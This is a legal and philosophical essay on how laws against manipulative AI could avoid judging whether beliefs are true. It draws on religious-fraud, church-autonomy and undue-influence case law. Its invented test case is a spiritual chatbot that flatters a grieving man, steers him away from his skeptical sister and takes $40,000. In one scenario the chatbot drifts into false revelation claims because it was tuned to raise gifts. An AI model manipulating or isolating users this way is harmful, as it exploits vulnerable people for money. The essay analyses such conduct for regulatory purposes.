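# Regulating manipulative AI without judging whether beliefs are true

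## What manipulation is and why courts avoid judging beliefs

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Lawmakers have begun to forbid it in artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, and several US states passed laws in 2025 and 2026 on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user over time.

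Any such ban needs a way to tell manipulation from persuasion, which is legal and part of most public life. Checking whether the person ended up believing something false works well enough for a claim about a car's mileage, but not for the claim that God hears prayers or that private property is theft. To test the claim about prayer, a court would have to rule on theology, which US judges may not do and European states have a duty to avoid. If courts tested the claim about property, officials could punish a doctrine by declaring it an error.

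### An invented case

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A company sells a chatbot that acts as a spiritual guide. A bereaved man of 62 talks with it every night for three months. The chatbot tells him that it transmits the words of a higher being. It praises him and discourages him from seeing his sister, who is skeptical. It also says the spiritual practice it teaches lowers blood pressure and that half of all gifts to the company fund a shelter. By the end of the three months, he has given the company $40,000.

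In a second invented version of the case, a political doctrine replaces the religious one. The chatbot now claims to speak for the only movement that understands where history is heading, and it recommends the movement's daily routine as a practice. Everything else stays the same, including the nightly talks, the praise, the sister, the blood pressure, the shelter and the money. A neutral test should give both versions the same verdict, because if the company won one case and lost the other, the outcome would depend on the doctrine.

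### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, starts from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail and discusses what they might have in common. For a legislator, it also matters that some of the competing definitions require judging the belief that the target ends up with.

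One common idea is that manipulators bypass reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them, where a hidden message makes someone want a drink. It doesn't cover guilt trips, because the target is thinking the whole time. Under a looser reading, every non-rational influence is manipulation, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Neither reading depends on whether the resulting belief is true, but Massimo Renzo's more careful version comes closer. Renzo describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, but "reasons" can mean the reasons people think they have or the reasons they actually have. On the second meaning, a judge in the invented case would have to decide whether the man had good reason to give money to a higher being's messenger.

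Other philosophers treat secrecy as central to manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. AI researchers have taken up the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user, and presents a chat interface that flags manipulative tactics as they occur. On this account, covertly steering someone toward a belief is manipulation whether the belief is true or false, which makes the account attractive for a neutral law. But a good deal of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging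 or the aim, and when the chatbot tells the man to stay away from his sister, he can see what it is telling him.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 account deals better with that. He held that people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness, and that pressure is manipulative only when they direct it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent, give a related example: a patient who isn't convinced about a drug takes it anyway because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The drug may be exactly what the patient needs. In the invented case the weakness would be grief, which is the same in both versions. Choosing which weaknesses count can still involve judging beliefs, though. Anyone who regards faith as a weakness of mind will find manipulation in every sermon, so a law on this model has to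 name conditions that people can have whatever they believe, such as bereavement, illness or dependence.

The account of manipulation that relies most on truth treats it as trickery. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account, though he rejects it. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Philosophers disagree about whose standard applies. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which would require a court to find out whether a higher being really speaks through the software. Noggle and Claudia Mills use the manipulator's own standard, under which the manipulator offers reasons that he himself considers bad. A court could then examine sincerity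 instead of theology, as the US Supreme Court did for religious fraud in *United States v. Ballard* in 1944.

Sincerity, however, requires a speaker with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever raises purchases or time spent on a platform. It could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a human had picked them. One can answer that manipulation never required intent, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or that it does so only in a looser sense. Klenk proposes that manipulators are negligent in that they influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons. A related proposal is that the fault lies with designers who took too little care to keep a system from working manipulatively. This is practical for lawmakers because a company can owe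 a duty of care, and a judge can examine what the company did without asking what anyone believed.

Perhaps no single definition fits manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it is a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition is possible, but he proposed a legal right against manipulation that same year. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments can properly regulate.

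### How true beliefs can come from manipulation

Even without any constitutional obstacle, truth would be a poor test of manipulation. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who wants a 90-year-old patient to turn down an expensive treatment. The doctor tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do. Both statements are true, but the doctor's choice of wording leads her to refuse.

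In another of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and needs your trust first. Until then, they give you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. But they have to leave the country before telling the lie. Everything you came to believe was well founded, but if you later found the plan in a diary, you could reasonably say that this person had been manipulating you all along. Gorin explains that manipulators care about whether a reason works, and good reasons often work best.

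In one example, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. A believer and an atheist can disagree about Scripture and still agree that the candidate manipulated those voters.

These thought experiments persuade only readers who share the intuition. Someone could reply that the would-be liar had a wicked plan but did nothing manipulative until the lie. Gorin's conclusion would also be very broad as a rule of law. Gorin counts as manipulative a candidate who cares only about global warming, adopts popular positions on everything else in order to win, and argues for them well. A statute that covered her would also cover many politicians who choose positions by reading polls. The doctor's case is harder to dismiss because the technique can be described and tested without evidence of private motives. Conversely, a priest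 who openly and sincerely teaches a doctrine that happens to be false has clearly manipulated nobody.

### Why judges stay out of doctrine

Much of the American rule grew out of disputes over church property. In 1966 two Presbyterian congregations in Savannah, Georgia, broke with their national church and wanted to keep their buildings. They objected to the ordination of women and to church pronouncements on the Vietnam War, among other things. Under Georgia law the national church could claim the buildings only as long as it kept to the teachings it had held when the congregations joined. A jury therefore had to decide whether the church had substantially abandoned its original doctrine, and the jury ruled for the congregations.

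The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* (1969). Justice William Brennan wrote that the jurors had to interpret the old doctrines to see whether the church had departed from them, and then decide how much those doctrines mattered to the faith. He concluded that the First Amendment forbids civil courts to do either, and quoted an 1872 case, *Watson v. Jones*: "The law knows no heresy." Courts could still settle church property disputes by neutral principles of law, meaning the rules they apply to all property.

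Lawyers call the broader rule that courts may not decide whether a religious teaching is true or what it properly means the religious question doctrine. The article *Is There a "Religious Question" Doctrine?* compares it to the rule that US courts don't decide political questions. According to the Pew Research Center, the 1969 decision based the rule on the Constitution, so it bound state courts as well as federal ones, and a 1976 decision stopped state courts from asking whether a church had removed a bishop "arbitrarily". *Judicial Power and Church Autonomy* (Nestor, 2026) reports that church autonomy is widely accepted, but that courts and scholars remain split over hard questions, including how it relates to judicial power.

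The doctrine has never given religious speakers general immunity. The *Watson* passage Brennan quoted grants the right to teach any religious doctrine that does not violate "the laws of morality and property" or infringe personal rights. In the invented case, a US court could ask where the shelter money went, but not whether the higher being exists.

European states reach a similar result through a duty of neutrality. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the state has no power to assess the legitimacy of a conviction that is sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important. The court applied Article 9 against two governments in June 2026. Italy had refused Jehovah's Witnesses an agreement that would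 have given them a share of tax revenues, and the law blog Religion Clause (2026) reports that the judges rejected the government's arguments about the group's positions on blood transfusions, military service and voting. The other case concerned Bulgarian municipal rules against door-to-door preaching. Pagotto's *Velev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2026) explains that the rules failed partly because the authorities had not separated harassing conduct from peaceful missionary visits. A town may still act against harassment if it identifies the harassing conduct.

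Judges can stay neutral without ignoring religion altogether. *Freedom of belief vs freedom of expression* (Cranmer, 2026) discusses an Armenian case in which national courts had remarked that a group's beliefs differed from those of the Armenian Apostolic Church. The European court saw no breach in that remark, because it noted a difference without assessing the beliefs' legitimacy.

Between 1979 and 1984, the German federal government warned the public about new religious movements, including the followers of the Indian mystic Osho. It called them a "psycho-sect", "destructive" and "pseudo-religious", and alleged that they manipulated their members. The European Court of Human Rights' *Leela Förderkreis e.V. and Others v. Germany* (2008) recounts how Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2002 that the government could say "sect" and even "psycho-sect", but could not use the other two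 terms or allege manipulation, because it had given no substantiated reasons for these three claims. An allegation of manipulation sounds like a judgement on conduct, but when officials have no conduct to point to, it becomes a judgement on a creed, as "pseudo-religious" plainly is. The ruling seems to leave room for the allegation when there is evidence behind it.

### Why political doctrine takes a different route

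In the United States, the religious question doctrine would not help the company in the second version of the invented case. Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, describes how courts separate religious beliefs from other beliefs in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*. The Supreme Court once accepted that a conscientious objector's belief could count as religious if it filled the place of God. It later contrasted the Amish with Henry David Thoreau, saying that his rejection of society was philosophical and personal, so the Constitution's religion clauses did not cover it. Courts often use three factors from a 1979 case: whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as ritual or clergy. An ordinary party programme would be unlikely to qualify as religious under these factors.

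Political doctrine gets its protection from freedom of speech instead, which makes courts suspicious of rules that apply because of the opinion someone expresses. The religious rule stops judges from deciding whether a doctrine is true, while the speech rule lets anyone, including a judge, call a doctrine false but limits what the government may do to people who spread it. Without that limit, a government could suppress ideologies it considered false, and it would probably start with its opponents'. In Europe, Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects pacifism, veganism and attachment to secularism as well as religion, but the European Court of Human Rights has said that it doesn't cover every opinion or conviction.

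May's argument shows how unstable the boundary is. He applies the 1979 factors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the related rationalist community. He concludes that their beliefs about AI are religious by legal standards, though he concedes that the third factor is the hardest for them to meet. If liability for manipulation depended on that classification, the company's lawyers would spend the trial arguing about rituals and clergy, and the court might never consider the three months of nightly conversations, the sister or the 40,000 dollars.

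## Religious fraud and the test of sincerity

Fraud law punishes people who obtain money by lying. US courts are not allowed to rule that a statement about God is false, so prosecutors have tried to show that the speaker didn't believe it. Under this sincerity test, the court judges whether the speaker believed the claim. The leading case concerned a family who, like the chatbot in the invented example, said they passed on the words of higher beings.

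### The trial of the Ballards

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Ballard* describes Guy Ballard as a professed religious healer who led the "I Am" movement with his wife Edna. Their son Donald worked with them. Followers believed in "ascended masters", divine beings who stood between God and humanity, and above all in one named Saint Germain. During the 1930s the family ran a foundation and a publishing house, taught classes, broadcast on the radio and sold books, charts and phonograph records. They also accepted donations, which they called "love gifts".

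Prosecutors charged Edna, Donald and four associates with mail fraud over eighteen claims, which the Ninth Circuit's *Ballard v. United States* (1943) lists in full. According to the indictment, the defendants claimed that Guy, who had since died, had conquered disease and death. They also claimed that the family had cured hundreds of people, could produce money by supernatural means, and would pass on that ability to anyone willing to pay. They allegedly told followers to give the Ballards their savings because the end of the world was near, and promised that those who followed the teachings would not die but would rise bodily and could return to earth whenever they liked. Prosecutors alleged that all of these claims were false and that the defendants knew it.

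Early in the trial the judge met the lawyers without the jury, and both sides agreed to leave the truth of the teachings out of the case. He then told the jurors that it was not their concern whether Jesus had dictated the movement's texts or shaken hands with the defendants. They were to acquit if the defendants honestly believed these things, and to convict if the defendants did not and had used the mail to get money. The jury convicted Edna on seven counts and Donald on three, and acquitted the four associates. The split suggests that the jurors considered each defendant separately, but we can't tell from it whether they weighed sincerity or just each person's part in the business.

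The appeals court ordered a new trial in 1943. It reasoned that the indictment charged a scheme to make false statements, so the jury had to find that at least some of the statements were false. Judge William Denman also objected that the trial judge had not let the Ballards offer proof that their experiences were real. He argued that the best evidence that a woman honestly believes she met Jesus would be proof that she met him.

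In April 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that people "may believe what they cannot prove". If a jury could decide whether the Ballards' teachings were true, he argued, another jury could do the same with the miracles of the New Testament, and people could be jailed for preaching them. The government had defended the verdict by arguing that a few of the claims, such as the hundreds of cures, were a different kind of statement, and that the jury had ruled on those. Douglas answered that the trial judge had made no such distinction and had not let the jury decide whether any of the claims were true.

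The majority in *Ballard* held only that juries may not consider whether religious beliefs are true, and it sent the remaining questions back to the appeals court. It did not rule on the sincerity test, although lawyers often cite the case as approving it. Two years later, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ballard v. United States*, Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out that the justices had still not decided whether the government may prosecute someone for falsely claiming to hold a religious belief.

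### Two opposite dissents

Chief Justice Harlan Stone, joined by Frankfurter and Justice Owen Roberts, would have restored the convictions at once. He considered state of mind a fact that people can misrepresent, just as they can misrepresent their health. On this view, the fraud is pretending to believe, so nobody has to decide whether Saint Germain exists.

Stone would also have let courts test some of the claimed events. If a defendant said he had physically shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a particular day, Stone had no doubt that prosecutors should be allowed to prove he had never been in the city. They could also try to prove that the hundreds of claimed cures had never happened. Guy Ballard presented one of his books as written at Mount Shasta, California, in the late summer and autumn of 1930. At an earlier trial, the government had similarly argued that he wasn't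 there, and the family produced his letters to Edna to show that he was.

Evidence of that kind requires no theology. It can disprove Guy's story if he was elsewhere, but his presence on the mountain would not confirm a vision. Stone's approach also most affects religions that give dates and places for their miracles. It offers no way to test the claim of a preacher who says only that a master spoke to him "in the silence."

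Justice Robert Jackson wanted the whole case dismissed, although he saw nothing but "humbug" in the Ballards' teachings. He could not see how to separate what people believe from what is believable. He reasoned that the most convincing way to show that you believe a statement is to show that it has been true in your experience, and the best way to prove that someone lied about an event is to show that it never happened. A jury that cannot consider whether a statement is true therefore loses the evidence people ordinarily use to judge sincerity.

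Jackson also objected that jurors who have never had a religious experience are likely to disbelieve someone who reports one. He did not know how much private doubt would make a preacher a criminal, since even orthodox clergy may doubt parts of their creed. He also wasn't sure that followers give money because their teacher literally believes. If they found comfort in Saint Germain, it was hard to say that they hadn't got what they paid for. He thought the worst harm false prophets do is mental and spiritual, and that the Constitution puts that harm beyond the prosecutor's reach.

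### Whether jurors can leave truth aside

The trial record gives Jackson a good deal of support. When the case went back, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one in *Ballard v. United States* (1946), and Denman's dissent describes what happened at the trial. One juror asked a defendant whether he had ever "precipitated" anything, the movement's word for producing riches supernaturally, and, dissatisfied with the reply, asked again. The judge, who had ruled such matters out, then asked the question himself and told the jurors that it would be for them to decide. A prosecutor suggested in argument that the defence might have shown the court an example of precipitation. The jurors were also told that nobody they knew of had ascended.

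Denman was arguing for his dissent, but his quotations come from the trial, and the majority did not dispute them. The majority answered that advocates may argue with some passion, and that claims about gold differ from claims about walking with Jesus because gold would stay visible for anyone to check. That distinction is sensible and close to Stone's, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1944 ruling, under which the jury was not to decide whether any of the eighteen claims was true.

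Jackson's argument that a jury cannot judge sincerity without judging truth holds only in some cases. A person can invent a prophecy that later comes true, or sincerely report a vision that was a fever dream, so evidence about what someone believes need not show whether the belief is true. If a preacher writes to his accountant that he made Saint Germain up to sell records, a jury can convict him of pretending to believe without deciding whether Saint Germain is real. Jackson is right about the harder cases, where prosecutors have no such letter and can offer only the strangeness of the story. A jury that infers disbelief from strangeness has judged the doctrine, and it will do so more readily when the doctrine is unfamiliar.

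Two limits would address much of his concern. Courts could demand evidence of disbelief that would be just as damning if the creed were respectable, and they could require outright disbelief rather than doubt, which would spare most wavering clergy. But a careful fraud who never confides in anyone would go free.

Jackson added a technical objection when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1946. He read the mail fraud statute as requiring a provably false statement as well as knowledge that it is false, and the 1944 ruling prevented courts from finding a religious claim false. Stone would answer that the provably false statement is "I believe this". The majority never chose between these views, and dismissed the indictment because officials had deliberately kept women off the jury panels.

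### Evidence that needs no theology

Even Jackson accepted that religious leaders can commit fraud. If someone raises money to build a church and spends it on himself, prosecutors can prove the fraud from bank statements. The case is then about how he spent the money, and the donor's faith matters only as the reason for giving.

Diverted money is better evidence of insincerity than profit is. At the Ballards' trial, the jury saw the cost of printing a book, the price the family charged for it, and the amount they received in "love gifts" over particular weeks. The appeals court allowed these figures because obtaining money was part of the charged scheme. But they are weak evidence of what the Ballards believed, since sincere churches also sell books and collect donations. Hypocrisy is not much better as evidence, because a priest who breaks a commandment may still firmly believe in it.

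Some prosecutions avoid questions of belief. According to Syfert's *United States v. Ballard*, a federal appeals court cited the case in 2019 when it rejected a First Amendment challenge by Annamalai Annamalai. He had run a Hindu temple in Georgia that charged followers' credit cards for more than they had agreed to pay. A court can establish what a cardholder authorised without judging the rituals.

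### The tithing suits

The recent litigation over Latter-day Saint tithes shows how much can depend on the wording of a financial promise. Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints give the church a tenth of their income. James Huntsman, who later left the church, gave more than $1 million in cash between 2003 and 2015, plus shares. In 2003 the church's president, Gordon Hinckley, assured members that no tithing funds would pay for City Creek, a shopping mall redevelopment in Salt Lake City. He said the money would come from the church's businesses and from earnings on invested reserves.

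Huntsman's main witness was David Nielsen, a former manager at Ensign Peak, the church's investment company. Nielsen stated that his colleagues called all the company's funds "tithing" and that about $1.4 billion had gone to the mall. He said that when he asked the company's president how this fit the church's public statements, the president replied that the money had passed through other church entities so that people would not know its source. If a jury believed Nielsen, that reply would be an admission of concealment, which jurors could understand without interpreting scripture.

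All eleven judges ruled against Huntsman, but for different reasons. Judge Michelle Friedland, writing for six of them in the Ninth Circuit's *Huntsman v. Corporation of the President* (2025), treated the case as ordinary fraud. California law requires a misrepresentation, knowledge that it is false, intent to make someone rely on it, justified reliance and resulting damage. Friedland concluded that no reasonable juror could find a misrepresentation. Hinckley had distinguished tithes from investment earnings, and church leaders had long indicated that the reserves came partly from tithes. Ensign Peak earned about $3.9 billion in 2003 alone, far more than the $1.2 billion it set aside for the mall at the start of 2004. Huntsman also complained of a $600 million rescue of a church-owned insurer, but he could not point to any church statement about it.

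Friedland added that the church autonomy doctrine, which keeps courts out of a church's doctrine and internal government, did not apply because her analysis did not address doctrine or policy. The other five judges disagreed with her on this point. Judge Daniel Bress agreed that the church had misrepresented nothing, but he and three other judges thought a suit like this could never succeed under the First Amendment, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported. Judge Patrick Bumatay would not have considered the facts at all, because he thought the claims drew the court into matters of religious truth.

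The disagreement matters more for the next case than it did for Huntsman. If Hinckley had said only that no tithing would go to the mall, without mentioning earnings, a jury would have had to decide whether the income from a tithe is itself a tithe. An accountant can answer that if "tithing" is an accounting category, but a believer may understand it as a question about what belongs to God. Friedland could avoid the problem because the church had explained its own terms. A divided three-judge panel had read the same statements differently in 2023 and let the mall claim go ahead.

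The ruling did not bind courts in Utah. Deseret News (2025) reported that two other tithing cases were then before the federal appeals court that covers the state. It quoted a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the church and expected the ruling to be persuasive there.

### A bargain over a prayer

Sometimes the parties make the supernatural part of the deal. In *Pando v. Fernandez*, a teenage boy sued over a $2.8 million lottery prize. According to his complaint, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, Mrs. Fernandez knew he was devoted to a saint called Eleggua and thought that prayers to the saint might help her win. She gave him $4 to buy tickets and choose the numbers, and promised him half of any prize. A ticket won, and she claimed to be its sole owner. He first tried to freeze the money, and the New York Appellate Division's 1982 decision concerned a judge's refusal to freeze it.

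In 1984 the trial court ruled against the boy on the main claim because nobody could prove in court that a saint had made the ticket win. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1986. The suit could survive because of the bargain he described. If Mrs. Fernandez had promised to pay only if the saint caused the win, a judge would have had to rule on a miracle. But if she promised to share the prize when he had bought the tickets and picked the numbers and one of the tickets won, witnesses and a ticket stub could settle the dispute. Even a promise to pray would raise few problems of proof, because people can testify that they saw someone praying. Similarly, if a company sells a nightly prayer from a spiritual chatbot, a court can hold it to delivering the prayer but can't order a refund because the prayer went unanswered.

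### Who is sincere when a model speaks

The Ballards were at least capable of believing what they taught. When a chatbot says that a higher being is speaking through it, a court applying the sincerity test must first find someone whose belief is legally relevant.

The model itself is a poor candidate for a test of sincerity. One model can write a sermon for a believer and then a rebuttal for an atheist, and neither text shows whether it believes anything. If researchers could look inside the model and show that it encodes "a higher being speaks through me" as false, that might reveal something like a lie. But it might only reflect that most of the model's training data treats such claims as false, and a court relying on it would then be letting the majority opinion in that data decide a religious question. That would repeat the problem Jackson raised, in a form much harder for a jury to notice.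 A model also has no money to repay and cannot go to prison.

When a company builds a spiritual guide with another developer's general-purpose model, the religious beliefs of the engineers who trained the model are usually irrelevant, as a printer's are when he prints Bibles. The engineers may never have heard of the spiritual guide. Their beliefs become relevant if the developer deliberately trained the model to claim revelations.

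The person who wrote the instruction for the chatbot to present itself as the voice of a higher being is closer to the preacher, and their messages to colleagues may show whether they thought the claim was true. But that person may be a contractor who writes what clients ask for. A contractor's disbelief would not make a devout founder a fraud, just as a bishop is not insincere because an unbelieving assistant drafted his Easter address.

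That leaves the operator, the company that offers the chatbot and takes the money. Courts ordinarily hold companies responsible for what their staff know and do, so a court could ask whether the people who decided that the chatbot should make the claim, or who learned of it and let it continue, believed it. This seems the most workable choice, but it may be that nobody wrote the claim. The operator may have tuned the chatbot to prolong conversations and increase gifts, and the chatbot may have begun making claims about a higher being because grieving users responded to them. In that case, no human has asserted anything about a higher being, sincerely or not, until an employee reads the transcripts. The company then knows what its product claims, but it does not necessarily disbelieve the claim.

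Many companies will have no view on God. Fraud law in many places covers people who make a statement without caring whether it is true, so indifference may be enough for the mental side of the offence. But fraud also requires a false statement. A court can't find that the higher being is imaginary, so the only statement it could find false is an implied assurance that somebody vouches for the words. A company that openly sells "reflections generated by software in the style of a spiritual teacher" gives no such assurance. Like an atheist shopkeeper who sells prayer books, it does not commit fraud merely by lacking faith.

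A label protects the company only as far as it corrects the impression that customers get. If the chatbot says every night that it remembers being called by the higher being, and the staff who scripted this know that no such memory exists, a notice at sign-up gives the company little protection for inventing a personal history. The case is harder when the chatbot says only that the being works through the software. The label "Generated by software" is compatible with that claim, because a believer may hold that a spirit can guide software as well as a human hand. A judge who declared the two contradictory would be ruling on what spirits can do.

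### The invented case under the sincerity test

The promise that half of all gifts would fund a shelter is the easiest for the bereaved man to challenge. If bank records show that the shelter received nothing, and the managers knew it, he has a fraud claim regardless of what anyone believed about the higher being. The claim about blood pressure can also be checked under the consumer rules on health claims.

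The fraud case over the claim to transmit a higher being's words depends on what the company's files contain. A message from the product manager saying that the being is a device to keep lonely users paying would be strong evidence of pretence. The court could use it without deciding whether the being exists, if it accepts Stone's view that a false claim of belief is enough for fraud. If the founder prayed over every line of the instructions and believed them, this part of the case fails, even though the man heard the same words and gave the same money. A sincere founder could still have recruited him under a false name, the kind of concealment at issue in the *Molko* case. The test of sincerity would not detect that, and it does not cover the praise or the advice to avoid his sister.

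In the political version, the claims about the shelter money and the blood pressure lead to the same result. The doctrine is harder to treat as fraud, because fraud generally requires a false statement of fact, and a theory about where history is heading is mostly opinion and prediction. The man's lawyers would need the same kind of message, showing that the company only pretended to believe the doctrine. A court that ordered a refund for feigned faith but not for feigned politics would be treating the two doctrines differently. If it ordered a refund in both cases, it would have to explain why the ruling did not also cover campaign consultants who raise money for candidates they privately expect to be useless.

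## Undue influence and the test of pressure

Under the sincerity test, a devout founder could keep the grieving man's money whatever the chatbot had done to get it. The man might do better with a claim of undue influence. A court can undo a gift or contract when one person's pressure or position of trust overrode another's free choice, and the recipient's sincere faith is no defence. English judges developed the doctrine in disputes over relatives, advisers and clergy, and US courts apply versions of it.

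### How a claim works

The modern English rules come from the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). It concerned eight wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts and later said they had signed under their husbands' influence. Lord Nicholls wrote that a court must investigate "how the intention was produced", a phrase from an 1807 judgment. Lawyers call overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, actual undue influence. When one person trusts another so much that threats are unnecessary, the claimant relies on presumed undue influence.

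To raise the presumption of undue influence, the claimant has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the recipient, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it. Nicholls thought it would be absurd to drop this requirement, since courts would then have to presume that a child had bought a parent's Christmas present under pressure. Once she has proved both points, the recipient must produce evidence that she chose freely. If he has none, the court infers that he abused his influence. The worse the transaction was for her, the more convincing his explanation has to be.

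English courts presume influence in some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Allen (2022) adds religious advisers and their followers, citing *Allcard v Skinner*. The giver must still show that the gift calls for an explanation.

Recipients most often rebut the presumption of undue influence by showing that the giver had independent advice. The adviser doesn't have to approve of the gift, according to Estates Gazette's summary of *Etridge*. But Nicholls warned that someone can fully understand a gift and still be acting under another person's influence, so advice alone doesn't prove that the giver acted freely. If the recipient can't rebut the presumption, the usual remedy is rescission, in which the court undoes the transaction and the money or property goes back.

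### A vow of poverty

The leading religious case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), concerned a woman whose priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood in London in 1868, when she was 26. Her wealthy father died that year. She joined in 1870, accepted rules of poverty and obedience, and gave the Mother Superior large sums of money and railway stock. In 1879 she left for the Roman Catholic Church, and six years later she sued to recover £10,171.

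The trial judge ruled against Allcard. As Allen recounts, he gave most weight to the moment when she first learned of the vows and accepted them, with advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal looked at her situation when she made the gifts, by which time she needed the Mother Superior's consent to seek advice outside the sisterhood. The judges found no excessive pressure and accepted that the Mother Superior had not enriched herself, but they held that the Mother Superior had failed to rebut the presumption of undue influence. Allcard still recovered nothing, because she had waited too long to sue after leaving the sisterhood.

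The court in *Allcard* did not have to decide whether God wants nuns to be poor. Beliefs matter more when a court decides whether a gift calls for an explanation. Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large for "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". A vow of poverty leads people to give away nearly everything, which is extraordinary by that standard. Allen objects that the requirement that a gift call for an explanation therefore screens out no religious cases, and that religious recipients unfairly have to justify themselves.

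The 2002 Australian decision *Hartigan* supports this complaint. A follower of Hare Krishna gave the founders of a religious community her family home, worth $87,000, after reading scriptures about giving. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching. The judge still found undue influence, without finding any exploitation, and relied heavily on the size and imprudence of the gift. Apart from refusing the house, it is unclear what more the community could have done.

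Allen wants judges to pay closer attention to the beliefs that giver and recipient shared. He criticises a 2018 English ruling about a Hasidic family for finding undue influence without examining the claimant's former beliefs in any depth. But a judge who asks what a faith requires of its members may have to interpret its teaching, which US courts are not allowed to do. It would be safer to compare the gift with what other members gave, which account books can show.

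### Elizabeth Dovydenas's gifts

Elizabeth Dovydenas, an heir to the Dayton-Hudson fortune, had about $19 million when she joined The Bible Speaks, a church in Lenox, Massachusetts. In about a year she gave it almost $6.6 million. The Massachusetts bankruptcy court allowed her claim for the whole amount (*In Re the Bible Speaks*, 1987). On appeal, the First Circuit examined the gifts one at a time (*In Re the Bible Speaks*, 1989). The church's witnesses denied most of her story, but the trial judge had believed her and the appeals court accepted his findings.

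She gave the first $1 million in December 1984. The idea came to her after the church's founder, Carl Stevens, remarked that she seemed to be hearing from the Holy Spirit. She believed the gift would cure the migraines of Stevens's fiancée, Barbara Baum. Her husband opposed it, and the family's investment company wrote to suggest other ways of giving. The judges let this gift stand. They agreed that she trusted Stevens, but found his talk about her mission to give too vague to prove undue influence. She had also received outside advice and ignored it. Stevens had no duty to tell her that the money would not cure Baum, because her hope concerned the future, not an existing fact.

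Before the next large gift, Stevens, Baum and another church member told Dovydenas that the migraines had gone, though all three knew they had not. She concluded that her money could change history and planned to give $5 million in June 1985. In April, Baum told her that Romanian guards were holding a pastor and were probably pulling out his fingernails. She offered to give the money at once to free him. Stevens encouraged her, though he knew that the guards had released the pastor days earlier. He also told her to hide the gift from her husband, and supplied the wording of a letter from her saying that nobody at the church had known about it. The court undid this gift.

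It also undid a gift of $500,000 that December. Her husband was abroad and she was worried about her marriage when a church member staying in her house told her the church needed that sum for television equipment. By then she had replaced her lawyer, broker and accountant with people Stevens recommended, all of whom also worked for the church. The church kept a further $80,000 in smaller cheques because she had offered no evidence about how she came to write them.

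The First Circuit did not presume undue influence and left the burden of proof on Dovydenas. It said it relied only on secular statements and actions, and had not examined the church's teaching or anyone's sincerity. It did not need a theory of coercive persuasion, the idea that a group can break down and remake a person's beliefs. The claim of neutrality holds up well for the migraines and the pastor, since the judges had to decide only whether Baum still had migraines and when the guards had released the pastor.

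The test of pressure is harder to apply to the secrecy. Stevens told Dovydenas to hide the gift from her husband because, he said, Satan controlled him, and a court can't rule that claim false. It can count the isolation and ignore the reason given for it, which is roughly what the judges did. That approach is still somewhat worrying, because many sincere believers are wary of relatives who mock their faith. Much of the case also depended on lies that happened to be checkable. If the migraines had stopped by coincidence, the claim about the $5 million would have been weaker, even though Stevens would have had the same hold over Dovydenas.

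### Pressure without a relationship of trust

Pressure alone can amount to undue influence. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. After he had gone 40 hours without sleep, his superintendent and principal came to his apartment and urged him to resign at once. They said the district would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the arrest, and he signed a resignation. The charges were dismissed the following month, but the district refused to take him back.

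The California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) allowed his claim to proceed, without deciding whether his account was true. It described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", which comes very close to a definition of manipulation. Neither a lie nor a relationship of trust is necessary. The court listed seven signs of excessive persuasion:

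- discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once
- stressing the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of outside advisers for that person
- saying that there is no time to consult a financial adviser or lawyer

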